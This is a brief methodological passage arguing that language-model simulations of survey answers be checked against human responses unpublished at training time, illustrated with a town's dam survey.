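A model's success at reproducing a famous experiment is weak evidence that it can simulate answers to a new question, so at least one comparison should use human answers that were unpublished when the model was trained. For the dam survey, the town could put both versions to a few hundred residents and compare their answers with the simulated ones before using the simulation to test other wordings.
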